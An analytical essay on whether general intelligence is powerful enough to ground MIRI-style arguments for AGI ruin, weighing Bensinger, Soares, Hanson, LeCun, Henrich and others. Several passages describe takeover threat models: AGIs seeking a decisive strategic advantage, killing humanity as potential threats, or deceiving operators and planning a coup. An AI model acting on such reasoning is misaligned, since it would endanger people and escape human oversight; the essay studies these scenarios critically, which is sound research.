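# "General intelligence is very powerful" as a premise of arguments for AGI ruin

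## What does the premise claim, and what does the argument for AGI ruin need from it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level or above. General intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many different fields, including ones the solver was never adapted or trained for. Some researchers expect AGI to kill humanity or permanently take the future out of human control, an outcome they call AGI ruin. Much of their case concerns the goals such machines would have, but it starts from the claim that general intelligence is very powerful and that machines that acquire it will soon outdo people.

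The best-known arguments for AGI ruin come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for more than two decades. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, listed ten reasons for alarm, the first of which is that general intelligence is very powerful. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, had also put a similar claim first in *Four Background Claims* (2015), an essay on the premises behind the institute's work. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

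### Bensinger's first point

Bensinger usually uses "general intelligence" to mean "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc." Evolution shaped brains for other problems, and the result happened to work on astrophysics and on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics.

This definition picks out an ability by what people have done with it, and leaves open how the ability works and whether it is a single thing. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answer yes to the question *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* But they add that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality and that they can't quantify it themselves. As a rough guide, they call a mind more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. They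 advise looking at how much a mind can learn, since what it already knows is a poor measure.

This definition doesn't set a level of performance. Yudkowsky's entry *General intelligence*, written for the explanatory website Arbital, warns against treating "general" and "human-level" as synonyms, because a machine might be general and still weaker than a person. Bensinger therefore needs a threshold as well as a definition. He also had a practical reason to want one, because on some definitions GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model that spring, might already have counted as AGI. So he narrows his claim to "STEM-level AGI" (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), meaning AI with the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences. Such a system might still be unable to do physics because, like many clever people, it had never learned any.

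Bensinger conceded a month later, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), that "basic mental machinery" is vague. He offered a checkable substitute: the AI matches smart people at all the work scientists do in one hard science. When a reader asked which people he had in mind, he suggested perhaps the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates, and he wanted the work to include running experiments and using physical tools. The substitute requires only one hard science, while the original requires all of them. Bensinger can swap them because he expects an AI that can do everything in one science to be able to do the others. A sceptic about generality would dispute that, so anyone who adopts the easier test has already accepted part of the premise.

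Bensinger contrasts general intelligence with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo reasons superbly, but every hypothesis it can consider is a sequence of Go positions. A scientist has to consider sequences of states of the physical world, which nobody can simulate in full the way a program simulates a board. The scientist must choose a level of detail, ignore nearly everything else, and notice when to change levels. Because the problems vary so much, the rules of thumb for directing attention have to be general too. In *General intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a prank phone call at night, which could help AlphaGo win the next day's match by disturbing its opponent's sleep. AlphaGo has no model of phones or sleep and no way to acquire one, whereas a general AI with the same task could learn about both. Bensinger treats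 generality as a matter of degree: he counts AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, as more general than AlphaGo, and says that human brains aren't perfectly general either.

Bensinger calls this ability very powerful mostly because science is very powerful, and because having all the sciences at once is worth much more than the sum of their separate effects. Findings in one science contribute to another, researchers start whole new fields, and a single insight can open the way to dozens that depended on it. The other large part of his claim is about automation, as he expects STEM-level AGI to overtake human scientists immediately or very soon after its invention.

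The gloss shifts the subject from general intelligence to science. Few people would deny that science is powerful, but it is the work of many people over centuries, with instruments and libraries. The premise also depends on how much of that power comes from the ability of any one mind.

### Soares's four claims, and three to separate

The 2015 essay by Soares breaks the ground up more finely. His four claims are:

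1. People have a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals in different fields.
2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than people.
3. If people create highly intelligent AI systems, the decisions of those systems will shape the future.
4. Highly intelligent AI systems won't be beneficial by default.

Bensinger's first point combines Soares's first two claims and relies on the third. It also makes the second claim stronger. Soares wrote that machines *could* far exceed people, and that human-equivalent machines would probably arrive within a century. Bensinger adds that machines will overtake people quickly once STEM-level AGI exists. He argues separately for the fourth claim, which is about whether the systems will do good or harm.

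Soares also tucks a piece of history into his first claim. People dominate other species, he writes, because they are more intelligent, and strength or agility had little to do with it. That is a different assertion from the assertion that people have a general ability, and it needs different evidence. With it pulled out, the premise comes to three claims:

- A: Generality is real. People have an ability that works across very different fields, including ones that evolution never prepared them for.
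- B: That ability explains why people dominate other species.
- C: Machines that acquire the ability will soon exceed people.

One can accept some of these claims without the others. In *General intelligence*, Yudkowsky separates A from C by noting that an AI might far outperform people just by running faster and sharing information between machines at high bandwidth, without any deep superiority in how it thinks. He observes that people who believe in general intelligence also tend to expect large returns from improving it. He thinks the two beliefs fit together, because if many fields share the same underlying subproblems, getting better at those subproblems helps in all of those fields.

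### Where the premise does its work

The philosopher David Chalmers had asked whether a canonical statement of the argument for AGI ruin existed, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger replied that the real reason people expect ruin is a probabilistic judgement from many lines of evidence, and then wrote out a deduction anyway, to give critics something to aim at. In it, "alignment" is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The five premises, in brief:

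1. *Substantial Difficulty of Averting Instrumental Pressures.* By default, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can, since people are potential threats and use up resources.
2. *Substantial Difficulty of Value Loading.* By default, STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival as an end.
3. *High Early Capabilities.* By default, developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs to the point where the systems understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
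4. *Conditional Ruin.* If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination very probably won't come before STEM-level AGI, then the first three premises make it very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill everyone.
5. *Inadequacy.* Those breakthroughs very probably won't come in time.

The argument relies on the power of general intelligence in its High Early Capabilities premise. Bensinger dates the invention of STEM-level AGI to the first moment when a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working system within a year, and he counts systems as "early" if developers build them in the five years after that moment.

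He divides the premise into three subclaims: some early developers will be able to make dangerously capable systems; if some can, many soon will be able to, because AI techniques spread quickly; and if many can, somebody will. The second and third are about competition and carelessness. Only the first depends on what general intelligence can do, and it requires a system capable enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it pursues one.

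A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in capability large enough to overpower all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and writers on international rivalry now use it too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies it to an actor that can use AI to keep or widen its lead indefinitely and turn that lead into lasting global advantage. In Bensinger's argument, the AI system itself holds the advantage. Soares allowed for both possibilities in 2015, writing that a machine could gain the upper hand "for itself or for its operators".

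Yudkowsky asserts in *AGI ruin* that a sufficiently powerful cognitive system with even a moderate channel to the outside world could bootstrap to overpowering capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. Bensinger cites this, along with comments in which Soares argues that cognition is very likely the bottleneck. Soares also thinks the returns to better thinking are lumpy. Someone who does 90% of the reasoning needed to design a working nanomachine doesn't get 90% of its effect, and Soares expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds.

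Readers of Bensinger's post disputed this step. One argued that extra cognition speeds up technology less and less, because it can't replace experiments or the work of solving practical problems that arise along the way. *The Problem* partly agrees. It describes a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking at ten thousand times normal speed, but says such a nation wouldn't develop technology ten thousand times faster, because testing takes time. MIRI replies that very fast thinkers would plan like the designers of space probes, who use inexpensive simulations and test rarely, and would favour very small machines that can run experiments quickly. This is a reason to expect a large lead, but it doesn't establish how large a lead would be decisive or how long a rival would have to respond. Soares expected a "clear 'yes'" on decisive advantage but called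 it the most uncertain of his claims.

Bensinger is open about the state of the case. MIRI, he writes, has never produced a canonical argument with all its reasons for expecting STEM-level AGI to be very powerful; he can only point to scattered sources. He also names some defeaters, meaning facts that would sink the subclaim:

- STEM-level AGI is impossible, perhaps because something special about human minds lets people do science.
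- No way exists to turn intelligence into control of the world.
- Ways exist, but early STEM-level AGIs won't be smart enough to use them.

This list does not include the modules view, which holds that people have only a bundle of special-purpose skills. Soares answered that view in 2015, and by 2023 Bensinger seems to have considered the question settled.

### Capability without goals

High Early Capabilities concerns only what a system could do if it wanted to, while the first two premises address whether it would want to. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) makes a similar division, with one premise that AI systems will become extremely powerful and another that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. A person can accept that general intelligence is enormously powerful and expect a wonderful future from it, or fear it for reasons unrelated to what the AI wants.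 Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would give, along with easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI goes rogue.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the two halves rely on different senses of "intelligence". The claim about superintelligence requires "general" intelligence, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal requires only "instrumental" intelligence, so an argument that combines them is invalid. Häggström (2021) agrees that their formalisation captures an important part of how many researchers reason, but defends the standard argument against the charge of invalidity. Bensinger's wording is less vulnerable to the objection, because he defines general intelligence as whatever lets us do astrophysics, and skill at astrophysics doesn't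 obviously bring concern for human beings with it. Someone who thinks it does disagrees with the premise about value loading, and can still accept the claim about power.

Bensinger doesn't keep the capability premise entirely separate from claims about goal-directed behaviour. He also argues that scientific work requires directing one's own thoughts so ruthlessly that a system capable of it will be hard to keep from steering outcomes in the world. This inference from what general intelligence involves to how a system will behave goes beyond the capability premise, so one can reject it and still accept the premise in full.

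### If A, B or C were false

Suppose A fails, and people have many separate skills with no general ability behind them. An AI could then be brilliant at chemistry but useless at deceiving its operators or planning a coup, unless someone built those skills too. Yudkowsky uses cars to argue the opposite case, saying that a system that can drive blue cars is a tiny step from driving red ones because the underlying work is the same. Belief in generality affects how close one thinks chemistry is to deception. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* traces the most pessimistic views to the belief that generality is all-or-nothing, so that an AI couldn't be a genius engineer without also being a genius schemer. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the milder view that generality comes in degrees.

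Without A, the ruin argument would lose its reason to expect AI to gain dangerous skills that developers weren't trying to build. It wouldn't fail entirely, because developers might build the full set of skills on purpose, and the leading companies say they want AI that can do anything a person can. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* also includes an argument for loss of control that may work if AI has advantages such as speed, numbers, ease of copying or better coordination, rather than better thinking.

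Losing B would leave the deduction standing as written, since none of the five premises mentions human history, but it would weaken the evidence behind it. Human dominance is the only large example we have of intelligence leading to control of a planet. If something other than intelligence explains that dominance, Bensinger's second defeater, that intelligence offers no route to taking over the world, becomes much harder to dismiss. MIRI would have to rely on narrower evidence, such as Soares's observation that technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals in war.

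The argument depends most on C, which can fail in two ways. Machines might stall near the human level, or they might pass it slowly. Cappelen and colleagues describe a "technical plateau", in which scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In that case, High Early Capabilities is false. Bensinger has a partial fallback, since he expects that several early AGIs could kill everyone together even if no single one could. Slow progress would weaken the forecast that AGI will probably kill everyone more than the claim that AGI is dangerous. Bensinger attributes much of the difficulty to time pressure. He thinks humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of inventing STEM-level AGI, plausibly within three months or a year, and he says that decades would leave far more room to try things, fail, and build political will. Even a few years might matter a good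 deal. A commenter on *The problem*, as MIRI's 2025 text appeared on the forum LessWrong, judged that a three-year window with near-human AGIs would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely. That is one person's estimate, but it is hard to dispute that such a window would lower the risk. The Inadequacy premise covers only breakthroughs made before the invention of STEM-level AGI, but if machines stayed near human level for a generation, later breakthroughs could still arrive in time.

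## Is general intelligence one ability, many skills or an illusion?

When Soares answered the modules view, he named the economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier worked in AI research for nine years, as someone who had argued for versions of it. Responding in 2014 to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He argued that a brain does these tasks with modules, components that each do one kind of task, and that most tasks need many modules at once. On this view, a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and performing much better across the same range requires making thousands of modules much better.

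Hanson was arguing against the forecast that one small project could improve its AI fast enough to take over the world within weeks. He asked readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, will be powerful and has something to do with iron and coal. They might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry, carries it into the city square and commands everyone to bow down. But industry is spread across thousands of places and needed thousands of inventions. Hanson concluded that if "intelligence" is only a word for having many good modules, there is no one place to improve it.

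Hanson concedes a good deal with this analogy, because industry did turn out to be enormously powerful. He also agrees that people outcompeted the other primates, though he credits modest brain differences that allowed culture to spread innovations. His argument counts against claim C, about how soon machines will pull ahead, and against the idea that a single project or system could pull ahead alone. It counts much less against the idea that a mind with all the right parts can do a great many things.

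Soares found the "disparate modules" view implausible because people so readily master fields that were foreign to their ancestors. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains the same argument. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles deep, yet people have gone faster and deeper in vehicles they designed, although their ancestors had no instinct for building submarines. However, Soares also wrote in MIRI's 2015 essay that general intelligence presumably comprises a number of faculties and the interactions between them.

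His view is closer to Hanson's than the labels suggest, since both think the brain has many components. They disagree about how many of them matter, and about how much a component that evolved for one job helps with others. Soares thought a relatively short list of key insights might be enough to build a general AI, whereas Hanson expects thousands of separate improvements. In a 2015 summary for MIRI, Bensinger wrote that the faculties behind skill in different sciences overlap heavily. Yudkowsky illustrates such overlap in *General intelligence* with an example he calls hugely oversimplified. To an ancient Greek who knows nothing about brains, captaining a ship and working a forge look like unrelated trades. But both involve breaking a long task into nested stages and correcting one's movements from moment to moment, so a brain that improved at those two things would improve at both trades.

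Hanson's answer to the evidence from unfamiliar fields is that people are bad at most mental tasks that were irrelevant to their ancestors. He wrote this in *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The point is fair up to a point, since few people can multiply 317 by 913 in their heads. But a mind with only modules for ancestral tasks would make no progress at all in number theory. Soares's evidence therefore rules out the strong modules view, on which there is no generality to acquire. It doesn't rule out Hanson's own view that people handle new tasks by combining old modules in new ways, which is compatible with Claim A.

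### What the general factor can and can't show

Psychologists have a statistic that seems directly relevant to this dispute, called the general factor, or g, which summarises in a single quantity how far scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor lay behind the pattern. In one of his examples, students' marks in French correlated at 0.67 with their marks in English and at 0.88 with the general factor.

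The pattern is about as solid as anything in psychology. Researchers often measure g by the first principal component, the weighted total of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as one number can. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) reports that this component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human data, and that g strongly predicts job performance, education and health. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which looked for a similar factor in AI test scores, puts the usual human range at 40 to 50%.

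The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a model built from unrelated abilities can produce a general factor. Finding a general factor therefore doesn't establish that psychologists have found and measured general intelligence. The statistician Cosma Shalizi discusses Thomson's model in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010).

Suppose, for example, that everyone's mind has 100 modules, and the quality of each varies from person to person independently of the others. Each test draws on 50 modules picked at random, and the score is the sum of their qualities. Any two tests then share 25 modules on average, which is half of the modules each test uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5.

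If people take ten such tests, each scaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 10. When every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component weights all ten equally, and its variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, or 55% of the total. That is well inside the range for real people. The other nine components get 5% each. An analyst who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, even though the example was built without any common ability. As more tests were added, the factor would come to measure the average quality of all 100 modules, which is close to what Hanson means by intelligence.

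Shalizi offers this only to show that the evidence people cite for a single common cause doesn't prove there is one, not as a serious picture of how thought works. A passage quoted in *g a statistical myth* makes this clear. The same post calls for a credible theory of thought that fits the data and contains nothing resembling g. That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who claims that g is unreal, but Shalizi needs only the weaker claim, and the arithmetic is enough to establish it.

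The example is also hard to use against generality, because the first component explains 55% of the variance only when the tests share many modules. If each test drew on only 10 of the 100 modules, two tests would share one module on average, the correlation would fall to 0.1, and the first component would explain only 19% of the variance. To match human data, the model needs modules that each serve about half of all the tests. A module that useful is hardly special-purpose, and a mind full of them would be general in the way Soares describes. The overlap may instead be an artefact of the tests, which psychologists chose from among tasks that people can do, but in either case g does little to settle the dispute.

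More basically, g can't decide the matter because it describes differences between people, while the premise is about what people have in common and other animals lack. If every human being had exactly the same ability to learn physics, that ability would contribute nothing to the variation in scores, and g wouldn't reflect it. Yudkowsky compares relying on g to studying flight by asking whether some pigeons have a higher "Fly-Q" than others, when the thing to explain is how birds stay up. He does count g as some evidence for general intelligence, because he thinks that without general intelligence there probably wouldn't be IQ either. Thomson's model makes even that evidence weak. Yudkowsky relies far more on the comparison with chimpanzees, which can neither land probes on Mars nor prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and that comparison is stronger evidence.

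### LeCun and Hassabis on chess

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks human generality is an illusion. On a podcast in December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his reasons and the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun's main example was chess, at which he said people "suck" because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. He argued that people think they are general only because they can't imagine the tasks beyond them.

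Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in the technical literature, is the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis meant something weaker by general intelligence, an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He said that brains and today's large AI models both qualify because they approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. In response to the chess example, he said it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

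Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper argues that people define generality in human terms and then treat humanity as the model of it, which is circular. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by comparison with other people, since any decent modern chess program beats him. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which people can't do at a high level. LeCun and his co-authors deny that they have confused the two kinds of intelligence Hassabis distinguishes, since they think people have neither. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

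The rejoinder about Turing machines seems right. A home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks it could have worked out relativity. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find the one you need. Hassabis's remark about invention is the better argument, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves give it some support when they say that writing a program to beat Carlsen is not particularly difficult. People who can't search millions of positions in their heads can write a program that does.

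*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes another of LeCun's examples, which has the same weakness. LeCun says, plausibly, that if a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its million or so fibres in a random but fixed order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people. But a group of adults who had the scrambled signal on a computer could probably put it back in order, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similar in brightness, so fibres whose signals vary together are probably neighbours. The visual cortex is specialised for unscrambled input, but people have other ways of working on the problem.

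Some blind spots surely remain. Yampolskiy lists things that AI systems could do by 2020 and people can't, such as telling someone's sex and smoking habits from a picture of the retina. He agrees with LeCun that people aren't truly general, but he draws a much more alarming conclusion. If human minds cover only a small part of what a mind could learn, machines could far exceed them. He adds that an AI needn't be general to be dangerous, since superiority in a few strategic fields would be enough.

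### What "no free lunch" assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997). Roughly, no method of learning or optimisation does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that nobody could build an AGI if the definition requires it to handle literally anything computable.

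To see how the theorem works, suppose a predictor is given the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and must guess the fourth. There are 16 such sequences, and each of the eight possible openings occurs in two of them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Any rule for guessing gets one of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 8 out of 16 across all the sequences. Predicting that a pattern will continue therefore does no better than predicting that it will break.

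The result depends on counting all 16 sequences equally. If the sequences recorded whether the sun rose, the first rule would predict much better. In a 2019 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over all problems, while the problems that matter in our universe are not uniformly distributed, because its laws of physics make it a very particular environment. Yampolskiy also cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and others on why artificial neural networks succeed. Physical data tend to have symmetries, and nearby things influence one another more than distant ones do, so a learner that expects such regularities has an advantage almost everywhere. Most of the problems in the theorem's average are patternless noise that nobody needs to solve.

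The premise requires only an ability that works across the fields that real problems come from. Astrophysics and category theory are far apart by human standards, but both have plenty of structure to exploit. Yudkowsky anticipated a version of the objection. He notes that scrambling a long random text with a secure one-way code easily creates a puzzle that even a superintelligence can't solve, while a trivial program with the answer stored inside it can "solve" it. He thinks it would be a fallacy to infer from this that there is nothing remarkable about how much more people can learn than chimpanzees can.

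Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't need the uniform spread. Resources are finite, so a system that concentrates on one task will usually beat a system of the same size that divides its effort among many. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, succeeded by concentrating on predicting the shapes of proteins. The argument is sensible, but they grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and that a broad system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts. Hassabis also accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. The remaining disagreement is about how much performance a system loses by being general, and general intelligence could be a real ability even if that loss is large.

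### The same power under another name

The paper proposes replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which it defines as AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. It measures success by how fast the system learns new skills. The paper argues against calling this "general" because the definition leaves out the infinite number of useless tasks.

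The system that the paper sets as a goal would more than meet Soares and Yudkowsky's test for generality, which is how much a mind can learn. The tasks people can do include all the hard sciences, so such a system would have passed Bensinger's threshold for STEM-level AGI. They also include fraud, hacking and military planning. Someone who accepts the paper's case against the word "general" but thinks its goal is achievable has accepted nearly all of the premise's claims about machines, apart from the timing.

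The paper's one idea that would make a difference is to build many specialists and engineer the coordination between them, rather than rely on one mind that does everything. It argues that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. A protein specialist that knew nothing about people couldn't deceive them. But this would help only if the specialists stayed separate. Something has to learn each new skill quickly, and whatever does that has the ability at issue, even if what it produces is narrow.

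One can reject the idea that general intelligence is a definite thing and still worry about AI. The essay *general intelligence is not that definite* describes thinking as an open-ended process of finding and using good components for thought, such as words, mathematical concepts and the scientific method. On this view, there is no finished "general problem-solver" to discover. The essay still treats the creation of an AI smarter than humanity as a natural threshold that people should be concerned about.

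### Does the argument need a single scale?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks the risk argument depends on intelligence being one thing that a mind can have more or less of. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) criticizes Bostrom for assuming that intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". Bostrom's equations set the growth of a system's intelligence equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but objected that the argument depends on it, and that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence. Processing speed and memory size are real quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence in the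 sense that matters to the argument.

Bensinger replied in February 2015, in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He called the single scale inessential and pointed out that Bostrom had offered his equations only as illustrations, and had even suggested representing a mind's abilities as a surface in a space of many dimensions. Bensinger preferred a version of the argument, from Chalmers, that doesn't mention intelligence. In this version, people may be able to build systems that program better than people do, and those systems may build still better programmers. If programming ability goes along with various specific reasoning abilities, those will increase sharply too. Bensinger also saw no obvious reason to expect a number even as informative as g to emerge for AGI. He quoted Bostrom's remark that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what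 it could do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't guarantee broad ability.

So the argument can do without a single scale. But Chalmers's version still needs the different abilities to improve together, so Davis's objection keeps some force. Bensinger in effect admits this by listing as an open question whether an AI's other abilities would keep up with its programming or lag far behind. Davis was still unconvinced in 2019, when he told AI Impacts, for *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, that the chance of autonomous AI becoming one of our major problems within two hundred years was less than one in a hundred.

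Another reply to the review, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, agrees with Davis that Bostrom should have considered models with many dimensions, but still expects rapid progress unless all the abilities that feed into self-improvement run into obstacles. That seems too optimistic about rapid progress. It would be true if a strong ability could make up for a weak one, but if improving an AI takes several abilities together, one weak ability is enough to hold back progress. For example, a system that wrote code a thousand times faster than people, but was no better than them at judging which experiments were worth running, would spend most of its time and computing power on the wrong experiments.

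## Did general intelligence give humans their dominance?

Few people would dispute that human beings dominate the other animals, or that muscle isn't the reason. Claim B says that general intelligence is the reason, and Soares used it to argue that engineers could find out how to build the same ability. In his 2015 essay for MIRI, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People came to dominate other species by being more intelligent.
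2. The genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, and that was long enough for the human advantage to evolve.
3. Natural selection can't build much in so short a time, so whatever separates people from less intelligent species isn't extremely complicated. The building blocks must already have been there.
4. A relatively short list of key insights may therefore be enough to build a powerful general intelligence.

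At 25 years per generation, 2.8 million years is about 112,000 generations. That is very little time to evolve complex new machinery from nothing, but plenty to enlarge what an ape already has. Soares suspects that the building blocks of intelligence are far older, because dolphins also behave fairly intelligently, and the last common ancestor of dolphins and people was the size of a mouse.

The argument concerns the step from an ape's brain to a human one. Engineers don't start with an ape's brain, so they must first reach that level, which is a much larger step. Soares replied that AI was advancing too fast to think mouse-level intelligence was centuries away, and that reply looks stronger now than it did in 2015.

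A deeper problem is that steps 2 and 3 don't depend on what the few changes did. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that some of the small differences between people and other primates might help with communication. She adds that even if one powerful development separated us from chimpanzees, AI researchers might not find it at the same point in the process. If the crucial changes made people better at learning from one another, the list of insights could still be short, but step 1 would be misleading.

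### What the explorers lacked

Hanson holds this view, attributing human dominance to modest brain differences that let culture spread innovations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he explained language the same way and said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view.

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, makes the fullest case that humans owe their dominance to cumulative culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). Cumulative culture is the knowledge and technique that each generation learns from the last and adds to. Over many generations, it produces skills that nobody could work out alone in a lifetime.

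His best-known evidence comes from explorers who starved in places where other people lived well. In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across the interior of Australia. On the way back they ran out of food at Cooper's Creek and couldn't carry enough water to cross the desert to the nearest outpost. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* recounts that the local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to make bread from it too, but nardoo is toxic unless prepared properly, because it depletes the body's vitamin B1. Aboriginal cooks ground it, leached it with water and heated it. Burke and Wills also couldn't hunt well or make traps and fishing hooks, which Henrich says any local adolescent could do. Both men died, and Henrich concludes that "no general intelligence bailed them out".

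*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes a similar failure in a rainforest full of monkeys, which suggests that the desert and bad leadership don't fully explain the earlier one. In 1854 a party of 27 experienced American frontiersmen set off across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the indigenous Cuna. They broke their fishhook, failed to make another, and repeatedly poisoned themselves. Six died before a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

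Two Arctic expeditions come closer to a controlled comparison. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how Sir John Franklin's well-equipped expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846. All of the men eventually died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island in 1903, he went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to drive dog sleds, catch seals and make clothes from skins. His expedition lived through two winters there.

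Whole societies can lose knowledge as well. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, in northwest Greenland. For about forty years the survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. Boyd and colleagues report that the survivors remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them. When migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and their population grew.

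Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna reproduced a small version of this in the laboratory. They asked ten "generations" of volunteers to copy a picture with complicated image-editing software, and each generation left instructions for the next. Some volunteers could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the tenth generation, everyone who could learn from five was more skilled than everyone who could learn from only one.

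Henrich sums up by saying that the secret of human success is "not our intelligence". He is more careful in a paper with Boyd and Richerson, where they accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. They deny only that this is enough to explain our success.

The evidence supports the careful version. Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain, so any difference in how they fared had to come from something else. Comparing them can show how much knowledge matters, but finding out what the human brain adds requires comparing people with other animals.

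### Toddlers against apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, did so directly by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children could walk and talk but had not yet learned to read or count with written numbers. Ten of the 16 tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

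The researchers set two hypotheses against each other. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by about as much on both kinds of task. If people have a special talent for learning from and communicating with others, they should have been ahead mainly on the social ones. The percentages of correct responses were:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
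|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, so lack of exposure to people doesn't easily explain their low social scores.

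The tie on physical tasks depends on a single causality trial, in which the subject had to use a stick to get a reward that was out of reach. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. Without that trial, the children lead by about 80 to 63 on causality and by about 73 to 67 on physical tasks as a whole. The researchers noticed the children's advantage on the other causality tasks and allowed that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That would be much closer to what Soares means by general intelligence.

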